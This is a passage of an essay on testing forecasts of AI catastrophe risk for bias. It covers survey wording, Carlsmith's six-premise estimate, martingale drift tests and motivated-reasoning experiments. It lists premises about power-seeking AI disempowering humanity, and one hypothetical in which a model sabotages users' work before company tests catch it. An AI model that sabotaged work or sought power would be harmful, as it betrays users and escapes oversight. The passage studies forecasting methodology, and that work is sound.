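However, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received 1,321 answers to the wider question, with a mean of 16.2%, and 661 to the narrower one, with a mean of 19.4%. Given how much individual answers varied, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. The medians make the difference look bigger than it was, because people favour round numbers. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the narrower question, compared with at least 41% on the wider one, so a shift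 of about ten percentage points or less in the share of respondents was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The wording probably caused the difference. Naming loss of control may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine. Or some people may have taken the question to mean "If humans cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?", in which case a higher answer would be coherent. Researchers could find out by asking the same people both questions in random order and some weeks apart, because many people who saw the questions together would make their answers agree.

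Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when AI would match people. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, the dates should be close together. However, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the two questions were not quite equivalent.

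Estimates also depended on the form of the answer. People who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put that year 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. A writer who quoted only one result could make human-level AI seem twice as close or twice as far away as the other result suggests, without misreporting anything.

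### Percentages and "1 in X"

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters in the XPT spent four months trying to persuade each other and barely changed their views. Members of the public gave very different answers when only the format changed. In a survey alongside the tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

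In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of other probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, before filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The first drop is 13.6 in log-odds, more than twice the gap between the worried and sceptical groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues.

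The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which change mattered. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%". Someone answering in the "1 in X" format might therefore choose a larger X to express the same level of worry, but hardly one 750,000 times larger. The examples may have had more effect, by bringing very small probabilities to mind. The original request for a percentage may also have misled people by making them think of whole numbers from 1 to 99.

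If AI researchers are as easily influenced, the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys is weak evidence of what they believe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that many respondents gave much higher answers, which are hard to explain as failed attempts to express tiny ones. People who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave similar or higher estimates. The FAQ also notes that the effect has been seen only once and that the lower answers are not necessarily better.

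The point about rounding is reasonable, but whatever the college graduates meant, their median went from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The point about people who had thought more has the same weakness as Field's correlation between knowledge and concern, since the worry may have come first. The XPT offers better evidence for the reply. Superforecasters using its ordinary format gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI, and their highest and lowest non-zero answers differed by a factor of about 100 billion, so the format did not stop them from giving very small numbers. This suggests that the format has less effect on people used to working with probabilities, but doesn't show how much less.

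An experiment with AI researchers would be more informative. It could randomly assign them to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples of rare events. Even if the format shifted the answers of company staff and academics equally, it would still affect the headline estimate, so a sponsor could choose the format that produced an alarming or reassuring result.

### Six premises and many coherent answers

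Carlsmith (2021) gives an unusually explicit estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, defining such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

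Superforecasters later estimated probabilities for the same premises in a project that Open Philanthropy also funded. Carlsmith describes the project in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows his probabilities, the same probabilities lowered and raised by ten percentage points (capped at 100%), and the superforecasters' medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | Superforecasters |
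|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem worth using | 40% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
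| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% | 0.2% |

Ten percentage points is a small change for judgments this uncertain, but changing the probability of every premise by up to that much can give a final estimate anywhere from 1.6% to 12.7%. Every estimate in that range is coherent, so a motivated author could adjust each premise slightly toward the result they prefer, multiply correctly and pass every test in this section.

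Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He writes that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Other reviewers of the report used the same premises and disagreed far more. Eli Lifland and the philosopher David Thorstad both multiplied their probabilities correctly, but Lifland's came to 30% and Thorstad's to about 0.00002%.

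The superforecasters' numbers seem less consistent. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for all six being true was 1%. Each forecaster could still be coherent, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate two premises. One says 90% and 20%, another 20% and 90%, and the third 20% for both. Their overall estimates are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these multiply to only 4%, although all three people were coherent. Checking for coherence therefore requires each forecaster's own numbers.

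### Long chains and missing routes

Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's say that long chains of premises push estimates down, a problem the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Suppose the evidence warrants 95% for each of six premises, which makes the conclusion 74% likely. A cautious author who gives each premise 85% gets 38%. With twelve premises, the conclusion is 54% likely, but the cautious author gets 14%.

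People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the world must have been bad at controlling them, so complete disempowerment is more likely than it seems today.

Leaving out other routes to catastrophe also makes the estimate too low. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since a system could seek power without fitting all his premises. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

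Daniel Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage objection when he reviewed the report, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. These numbers are compatible if he thought other routes added 21 percentage points. If his overall estimate had been below 44%, it would have broken the second rule.

But using fewer premises can make an estimate too high. As Carlsmith told a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%. He did not consider this a strong check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

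The effect of a long chain also depends on which outcome the author breaks into steps. Nate Soares, another reviewer, argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Suppose survival requires six things and the right probability for each is 95%, so the risk of catastrophe is 26%. The cautious author who gives each 85% will put the risk at 62%. The same reluctance to give high probabilities therefore lowers the risk estimate when the chain ends in catastrophe and raises it when the chain ends in survival. An auditor could ask authors to estimate the risk both ways and report both results.

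### When inconsistent numbers reveal a direction

Coherence tests can show the direction of a bias when an author holds two inconsistent estimates and regularly publicises the higher one, or the lower one. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 3% when asked directly, but gives premises for exactly the same event whose probabilities multiply to 12%. The contradiction alone is not evidence of motive. But if the researcher uses the 12% figure in the title, the press release and evidence to a parliament, and does the same with similar pairs in other papers, the researcher is favouring the more alarming estimates.

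To test for directional bias, an analyst would list every pair of estimates that an author held at the same time and that should be equal under the rules of probability, then record which estimate the author presented more prominently. If an author with 12 such pairs chose at random, there would be about a 4% chance that at least ten choices went in the same direction, whether higher or lower. Pairs from a single paper are weaker evidence because one decision may explain them all. The analyst should also compare authors with different funders, since journalists and editors may push all authors towards the more dramatic number.

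Few published estimates can be tested this way. Carlsmith's 5% and his later figure of more than 10% can't be tested against each other, because the later figure replaced the earlier one. The two AI Impacts medians are a better pair, although they describe groups of respondents and not one author's beliefs. AI Impacts summarises the surveys as showing a median of at least 5%, and the 2022 write-up gave the range as 5 to 10%. Someone trying to raise alarm could have led with the 10%. This is slight evidence against a bias towards alarm in how AI Impacts reports its results, since it comes from only one pair of estimates.

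A clear pattern would show that an author selects numbers in one direction, but not that the publicised numbers err in that direction. If the warranted probability were 20%, the researcher who held 3% and 12% and always quoted 12% would be choosing the more accurate figure and still understating the risk. The test also misses authors who publish only one number or remove their contradictions before publication.

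## Looking for predictable drift in estimates over time

Someone whose estimates are coherent today can still revise them next year in a direction they could have predicted. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but feels fairly sure that the next few AI models will raise that figure to 10%. If the researcher already expects those models and knows how seeing them will change the estimate, the 5% leaves out something the researcher believes. An analyst who finds estimates moving in the same direction year after year may therefore have found a bias without knowing the true risk. However, a good test needs many independent questions, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe is only one.

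### Why expected worry belongs in today's estimate

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith described a pattern he had seen in others and in himself. A company releases a better model, people try it, and many who were not worried about AI become worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but often they had expected something like it. Carlsmith also gives an example about whether we live in a simulation. He felt more inclined to believe that we do after researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such experiments were coming and he had not doubted it.

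The rule he appeals to is the martingale property: a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. It follows from the rule that conditional estimates must combine to the unconditional one. If next year will bring either an alarming result or a reassuring one, then:

today's probability = chance of the alarming result × probability after it + chance of the reassuring result × probability after it

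Suppose a researcher thinks the two results are equally likely, and would estimate the risk at 16% after the alarming one and 8% after the reassuring one. Today's estimate should be the average, 12%. If it is 10% instead, at least one of the numbers has to change.

The property limits the chance anyone can give to becoming much more worried. Someone who puts the risk at 1% cannot give more than a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, or more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%, because their expected future estimate would then be above 1%. Carlsmith's own estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022. By his rule, he could have given such a rise up to a 50% chance beforehand, so one such rise is unremarkable.

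An unbiased estimate can be more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the average expected change is zero. Suppose very capable AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, with no risk otherwise. The risk today is 8%. There is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% when the AI arrives and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero, which average to 8%. Carlsmith concludes that some people with modest worries should expect them to grow a little. More often, someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely should expect to become less worried, since they expect the evidence to support their view. Counting how many people became more worried is therefore a poor test of bias, and an analyst has to average the changes instead.

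### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that requires no knowledge of the right answer or of the evidence people saw. It compares two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and disappears at 0% and 100%. For someone whose beliefs have the martingale property, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If a person moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

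(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

At the time of the revision, p is known, so the first factor on the right is fixed. The second factor averages zero because of the martingale property. The whole difference therefore averages zero for any number of revisions.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and a person who keeps revising the probability of two heads.

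| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and it falls to zero by the end. Movement has to equal the fall in uncertainty only on average, and none of the four sequences has a movement of 0.1875.

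People who change their minds a lot without becoming surer are probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew, while people who become sure with little movement are probably underreacting or reading new evidence as support for what they already thought. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events, and found 20% too much movement. The tendency was fairly stable. Among people who gave more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

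### Testing for a favoured direction

The algebra also shows that excess movement doesn't reveal whether people are becoming more or less alarmed. It appears when they drift towards 50% from either side, so a researcher who drifts up from 10% raises the statistic, as does one who drifts down from 90%. The test also misses drift that starts at 50%, where the first factor is zero. It would find no excess movement in a group whose members all moved from 50% to 75%.

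A simpler test, which checks whether the changes average zero, is better suited to detecting directional bias. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, but who then handled new evidence correctly. With 100 belief histories, the simple test detected the error in 52% of simulations. The movement test detected it in 6%, about as often as it would raise a false alarm. But the simple test detected overreaction and underreaction at most 10% of the time.

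A more targeted test is whether estimates move towards the answer a person favours. Augenblick and Rabin think this test would be better at detecting motivated beliefs, provided the analyst knows which answer that is. AI companies can profit from either alarm or reassurance, so the analyst would have to choose in advance which of the two to treat as the favoured answer.

Another check is whether people's initial beliefs predict how those beliefs later change. *Martingale Score* (2025) does this for language models by regressing the change in belief on the initial belief. The slope should be zero, and a positive slope means that opinions are becoming entrenched. In a panel of researchers, a positive slope would mean that worried researchers were growing more worried and sceptical ones more sceptical. If everyone's estimate rose by the same amount, though, the slope would still be zero, and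 the drift would appear only in the regression's constant term.

The test can detect selective attention to evidence, but a researcher who ignores all evidence also passes. Suppose a researcher at 10% faces a one-in-three chance of news that warrants 20% and a two-in-three chance of news that warrants 5%. If the researcher ignores the news either way, the estimate stays at 10% and doesn't drift. If the researcher accepts only the reassuring news, the estimate will average 6.7% afterwards, a predictable fall.

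Analysts can only study histories in which a catastrophe has not yet happened, and in those histories even an unbiased estimate of its risk should drift slowly downward. Suppose the risk by 2100 is 5%, spread evenly over 75 years. After ten years without a catastrophe or any other relevant news, the estimate should have fallen to 4.3%. The martingale property still holds, because there was a small chance that the estimate would jump to 100% instead. A researcher who still says 5% after those ten years must have found a new reason for concern or failed to update.

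### How much data the tests need

Augenblick and Rabin's movement test relies on a statistical approximation that works badly when beliefs hardly move. Their rule of thumb is to use the test only if the total movement across all the histories is at least 3. For an estimate that starts at 5%, the initial uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is also the expected movement by the time the answer is known. An analyst would therefore need 64 such histories (3 ÷ 0.0475 ≈ 63.2), or about 600 if the estimates start at 0.5%.

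These histories must be independent and must run until the answer is known. Sixty-four researchers' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 meet neither condition. Using unresolved histories is allowed but slow. A rise from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0025 to the total, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 revisions of that size.

Careless answers would also swamp the result, because random error adds twice its variance to the excess movement at each revision. If a researcher's answers to an annual survey vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the error adds 0.0008 a year, or 0.06 over 75 years. That is more than the 0.0475 of total movement expected from a perfect reasoner who starts at 5%.

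A single person's record can fail this test only if their estimates swing widely. For a rational forecaster who starts at 5%, the squared changes in the estimate should add up to 0.95 or more at most one time in twenty, and reaching that total would take swings as large as a jump to about 75% and back. Moving too little can't make a single record fail, because a rational estimate can move in one direction by tiny steps, as it does when years pass without a catastrophe.

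Analysts could instead ask researchers many short-range questions about AI, whose answers will become known, and check whether their estimates drift predictably. They would have to assume that researchers whose estimates drift on those questions also drift in their estimates of catastrophic risk. The same assumption limits the scoring of near-term forecasts.

### Why published dates are harder to test

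Many AI forecasters publish the year in which they expect some milestone and later revise it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that nobody can run their test on a series of such expected values without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. A jump from 1% to 99% is always large because probabilities run from 0 to 1, but a forecast of a quantity has no built-in scale. An expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times looks absurd if the final answer must be 0 or 1, but could be ordinary if the answer might be a thousand or minus a thousand. The movement in an expected value should match the fall in its variance, so the forecaster has to state the variance as well.

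Published dates are also usually medians, which need not have the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, and will learn next year which it is. The median today is 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2050, with an expected value of 2038. The forecaster can therefore predict that the median will move later on average, without having made a mistake.

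Surveys can avoid this problem by always asking for the probability that the milestone will arrive by the same fixed date. If forecasters publish their full distributions, analysts can calculate that probability themselves.

### A steady rise can be rational

Even if an analyst solves these problems and finds that people's probabilities always rise, this would not prove that they reason badly, as Molavi (2021) shows in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*. In his example, people start at 50%, and the evidence raises their belief to 80% a quarter of the time and to 100% the rest of the time, for an average of 95%. The table shows how each of them could be following the rules of probability exactly.

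| What the evidence shows | Chance the person gave it | How often it arrives | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good support for the claim | 31.25% | 25% | 80% |
| Proof of the claim | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Proof against the claim | 43.75% | Never | 0% |

The possible later beliefs, weighted by the chances the person gave, average 50%, as they should. The person's actual estimate rises every time because the contrary evidence they thought quite likely never appears. Someone who thought AI progress had a good chance of visibly stalling would become more worried each year it didn't, even if they updated correctly.

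Molavi proves that a rational person could hold almost any sequence of beliefs, given some view of what evidence to expect. The exception, roughly, is someone who gives an event no chance and later gives it some. Even that would be hard to test for in surveys, because people who answer 0% may mean a very small number.

This objection weakens tests of rationality more than it weakens the search for directional bias. If people's expectations about future evidence were wrong, their early estimates could still have erred in a consistent direction. But a steady rise doesn't show which estimates are wrong. The early ones may have been too low, with evidence gradually correcting them, or the later ones may be too high because an employer rewards alarm. Someone who has overstated the risk from the start and has seen little evidence since will show no drift.

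Molavi describes two situations in which the tests work again. In a laboratory, experimenters can tell people exactly how the evidence will arise. Outside the laboratory, analysts have to ask people what evidence they expect as well as what they believe. A simple way to do this is to ask panellists for their probability today and for the average of the probabilities they expect to give in a year. If the two differ, the panellist's answers contradict each other. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) comes close to admitting such a difference when it says that its author roughly knows which way he will revise his forecast next.

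People with a wrong view of the world would still pass this test. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) explains that they expect their own beliefs to have the martingale property because they don't question their assumptions, while a better-informed outsider can predict how those beliefs will change.

### What repeated forecasts show

For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, in mid-2025 and in April and May 2026, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. On the scale, credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is an 8 (a technology of the century), and the rise of humans is a 10. Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

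| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute matched each person's two answers, so people joining or leaving the panel cannot explain the change. Most participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. A higher score is not a sign of alarm, because the impact could be good. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

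LEAP's data have one advantage over published dates, which is that panellists gave a probability for every level of the scale. Augenblick and Rabin show that their equality still holds when an analyst adds up the movement and uncertainty across all possible outcomes.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) provides a longer record from fewer people. It lists Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts for the year artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the definitions behind the older figures vary somewhat.

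| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men's dates moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Some of these changes came from revisions to the group's forecasting model.

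The estimates moved towards later dates in 2025 and earlier dates in 2026, so an analyst who looked at only one of those years would have found a drift in one direction. The 2025 shift also went against the interest that a critic might attribute to an organisation that warns of fast, dangerous progress. Some of the press exaggerated that shift. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median, which can produce an apparent change even when the forecast stays the same.

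Lifland's earlier record looks more like drift, since his median moved earlier at every recorded revision from 2021 to April 2025. His estimates for a fixed deadline, 2036, allow a rough check. In 2021 he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by then. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies a chance of more than 50% by 2036. If his first figure was 12% and the two milestones are close enough to compare, he could coherently have given at most a 24% chance that his estimate would ever reach 50%. The rise is therefore notable, but it does not prove he made an error.

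His reasons for changing his estimates were mixed. He had started with late dates partly because he suspected that people interested in AI safety leaned towards early ones. Progress on tests was then faster than he expected, and in 2024 he changed his estimate again, at least partly, he thinks, because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. An analyst who saw only the dates could not tell how much of the change came from correcting an error and how much from the influence of colleagues.

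### Shared surprises and differences between groups

Forecasters who revise their views at the same time are often reacting to the same events. FutureSearch compared published forecasts by researchers and company heads, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Most of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. If ten people revised independently and were equally likely to move either way, all ten would move in the same direction about one time in 500. But these forecasters had all watched the same AI systems improve, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to several independent ones.

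The revisions in November 2026 had a common source too. Lifland and colleagues say they were influenced most by a METR report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. They estimate from it that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. Many others revised their timelines after the same report, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argued that they should have made many of those changes months earlier. One very surprising report is some evidence that the earlier forecasts were too slow, but that evidence doesn't get stronger when more people revise their timelines in response to it.

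Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating forecasts of the same event as related, but they had 291 events, whereas LEAP's impact question concerns only one. Suppose shared news moves the panel's average up or down between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Detecting a steady drift of 0.1 points per round would then take about 70 rounds, or more than 50 years at nine months per round, however many people joined the panel.

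Comparing groups helps because news that affects everyone equally cancels out:

change in group B − change in group A = difference in drift + difference in the news each group received + noise

If what remains varies by only 0.1 points between rounds, about ten rounds would be enough to detect a difference in drift of 0.1. Ten rounds would still take seven or eight years, and the comparison would not detect any drift that both groups share.

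LEAP's published results allow this comparison only for experts and superforecasters. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters' estimates rose faster. The narrowing alone does not show whether the superforecasters had underrated AI and were catching up with people who knew the field better, or whether they reacted more strongly to the same news.

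The comparison also depends on the scale. If both groups see evidence that triples the odds of a catastrophe, a group at 2% should move to 5.8% and a group at 10% should move to 25%. The second group seems to have reacted about four times as strongly in percentage points, but both have risen by 1.1 in log-odds. Analysts should therefore compare groups in log-odds, but use ordinary probabilities to test whether one group's changes average zero, because the martingale property does not hold for log-odds.

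Private information is harder to control for. Company staff may become more worried in March because of a model that academics first see in September. If the academics' estimates rise to match the staff's after the release, the staff probably had early evidence. If the gap remains after both groups have had time to study the model, early access becomes a less convincing explanation, and influence or selection a more likely one. To tell these cases apart, a panel would have to record each person's employer and the date of every answer, and keep asking for at least several months after major releases.

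## Comparing responses to alarming and reassuring evidence

If a researcher accepts reassuring evidence and dismisses alarming evidence, their views will drift in a predictable direction, but a panel survey could take decades to show it. An experimenter can test for the same habit in an hour by showing people alarming and reassuring evidence of equal strength and comparing how much each changes their views. Psychologists and economists have run many such experiments on other subjects, with mixed results. The most similar studies of AI risk either presented arguments mainly for one side or used arguments whose strength is disputed.

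### Motivated reasoning and Bayes' rule

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, contrast wanting a particular conclusion with wanting to be accurate, and argue that a person can want both at once. Wanting a conclusion to be true can affect what people remember, what they choose to read and how they judge what they read. The experiments described here mostly measure how people judge evidence once they have it.

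The benchmark is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In log-odds the rule is a simple sum:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

To allow for bias, Barron (2018), in *Belief updating*, gives each term its own weight. Adapted to AI risk, the equation is:

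new log-odds = d × old log-odds + a × strength of alarming evidence − r × strength of reassuring evidence

Strength here means the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the weights d, a and r all equal 1. Someone biased towards reassurance has a smaller a than r.

Suppose four researchers put the risk at 10%. Each reads an alarming study with a likelihood ratio of 3 and a reassuring one with a ratio of 1/3, and all have d = 1.

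| Researcher | a | r | After the alarming study alone | After the reassuring study alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 25% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Underreacts to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.1% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Leans towards reassurance | 0.5 | 1 | 16.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Leans towards alarm | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 6.0% | 16.1% |

Underreacting equally to alarming and reassuring evidence is a mistake, but not a directional bias. The effect of leaning towards reassurance accumulates, and after ten such pairs of balanced studies, that researcher would put the risk at about 0.05%. The changes need to be compared in log-odds because, in percentage points, the unbiased researcher moves up 15 after an alarming study but down only 6 after a reassuring one, which could be mistaken for a bias towards alarm.

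The weight on the starting belief, d, can also look like a bias. People with d below 1 give too little weight to their starting belief, so something they thought unlikely comes to seem less unlikely. A sceptic at 0.1% with d = 0.9 would double that estimate to 0.2% after reading a study that contained no information. Barron avoided this confusion by giving people starting probabilities from 1/6 to 5/6, so that he could estimate d separately.

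### Good and bad news in the laboratory

Many experiments have tested whether people respond more to good news than to bad. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) lists three that found they do and five that did not. The studies that found a stronger response to good news mostly concern self-image, such as how a person's intelligence or looks compare with other people's, though Barron notes that one study of self-image found a stronger response to bad news.

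Financial stakes seem to have less effect on how people weigh evidence. Barron asked people to judge from a series of unreliable signals which of two states was true, and promised some of them a large bonus if one of the states was true. Those promised the bonus did not give more weight to signals that favoured it, and the average participant came close to Bayes' rule. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports a precise null result for good and bad news about the world, with more than 1,500 participants.

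Asymmetry can also appear when people have no reason to prefer either answer. Coutts compared news about people themselves, news about money and neutral news, and found a similar asymmetry in all three. In other studies, people estimate their chance of a misfortune such as card fraud, learn the actual rate and then estimate again. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* defends the finding that people respond more when the news is good. But *Optimism where there is none* found the same apparent asymmetry for neutral events in three experiments with 300 people, which suggests a flaw in the method. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* then failed to replicate that result. A test on AI risk therefore needs a neutral topic for comparison.

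Results on climate change, which resembles AI risk more closely, also conflict. *How people update beliefs about climate change* found that people who doubted man-made warming changed their estimates after unexpectedly good news but not after unexpectedly bad news, while strong believers showed the opposite pattern. In the first study of *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 43% of the sample gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad news, and the average difference was not significant.

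The evidence for bias from political loyalties is firmer. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined many studies of whether people judge information more favourably when it suits their politics. They found an average correlation of 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). If disputes about AI risk work similarly, an experimenter should expect bias on both sides.

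Thaler's experiment shows how to test for motivated reasoning without researchers having to agree on how strong any evidence is. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as how crime had changed under President Obama. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied. Because they considered both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about which source had sent it. Yet they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was significant on eight of the nine political topics, and a replication a year later found it again.

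This design would work for facts about AI. An experimenter could ask what share of amateurs with language models completed all the core tasks in the Active Site laboratory trial, then tell each respondent that the answer is higher or lower than their guess. If company staff trusted "lower" more than "higher", and academics did not, the two groups would differ in motivated reasoning about that fact. Respondents must not already know the answer, so obscure figures would work better than well-known ones. The design cannot be used for the probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows whether a message about it would be true.

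### When opposite reactions are rational

In other experiments, people with opposing views disagree more after reading the same mixed evidence. Many psychologists have taken this as proof of bias, but Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *Apparent Bias* that unbiased people should often react this way.

Their main example is a study in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that briefly raised American readiness for war. Officials caught the error within three minutes. Supporters became more confident that deterrence was safe, and opponents became less confident. The incident is evidence for both views, since the warning system failed but the safeguards worked. Similar incidents would already have reassured people who think safeguards matter most, which is partly why they supported deterrence. Another such incident should reassure them again.

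The same could happen with AI. Suppose a company's tests catch a model sabotaging its users' work, and the company fixes the model before release. Anna and Ben both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that companies will keep advanced AI under control. On one reading, the important fact is that the company caught the problem, and such an incident has a 40% chance of happening if companies will keep AI under control and a 20% chance if they won't. On the other reading, the important fact is that the model misbehaved, and the two chances are reversed. Anna thinks the first reading has an 80% chance of being right, and Ben thinks it has a 20% chance.

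Bayes' rule takes Anna to 60% and Ben to 40% after one incident, and to 68% and 32% after a second. An experimenter who met them between the two incidents would see an optimist and a pessimist read the same report of the second incident and move further apart, although neither made a mistake or preferred either answer.

Benoît and Dubra predict that this effect will be strongest among experts who know the same evidence and still disagree, which describes much of AI risk research. They also predict that a population will not polarise over an unfamiliar kind of evidence, because its members did not form their opinions by interpreting similar evidence. Their argument shows only that polarisation can be rational. It cannot explain Thaler's result, because his messages contained nothing for an unbiased person to interpret.

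### Disagreement about the strength of AI evidence

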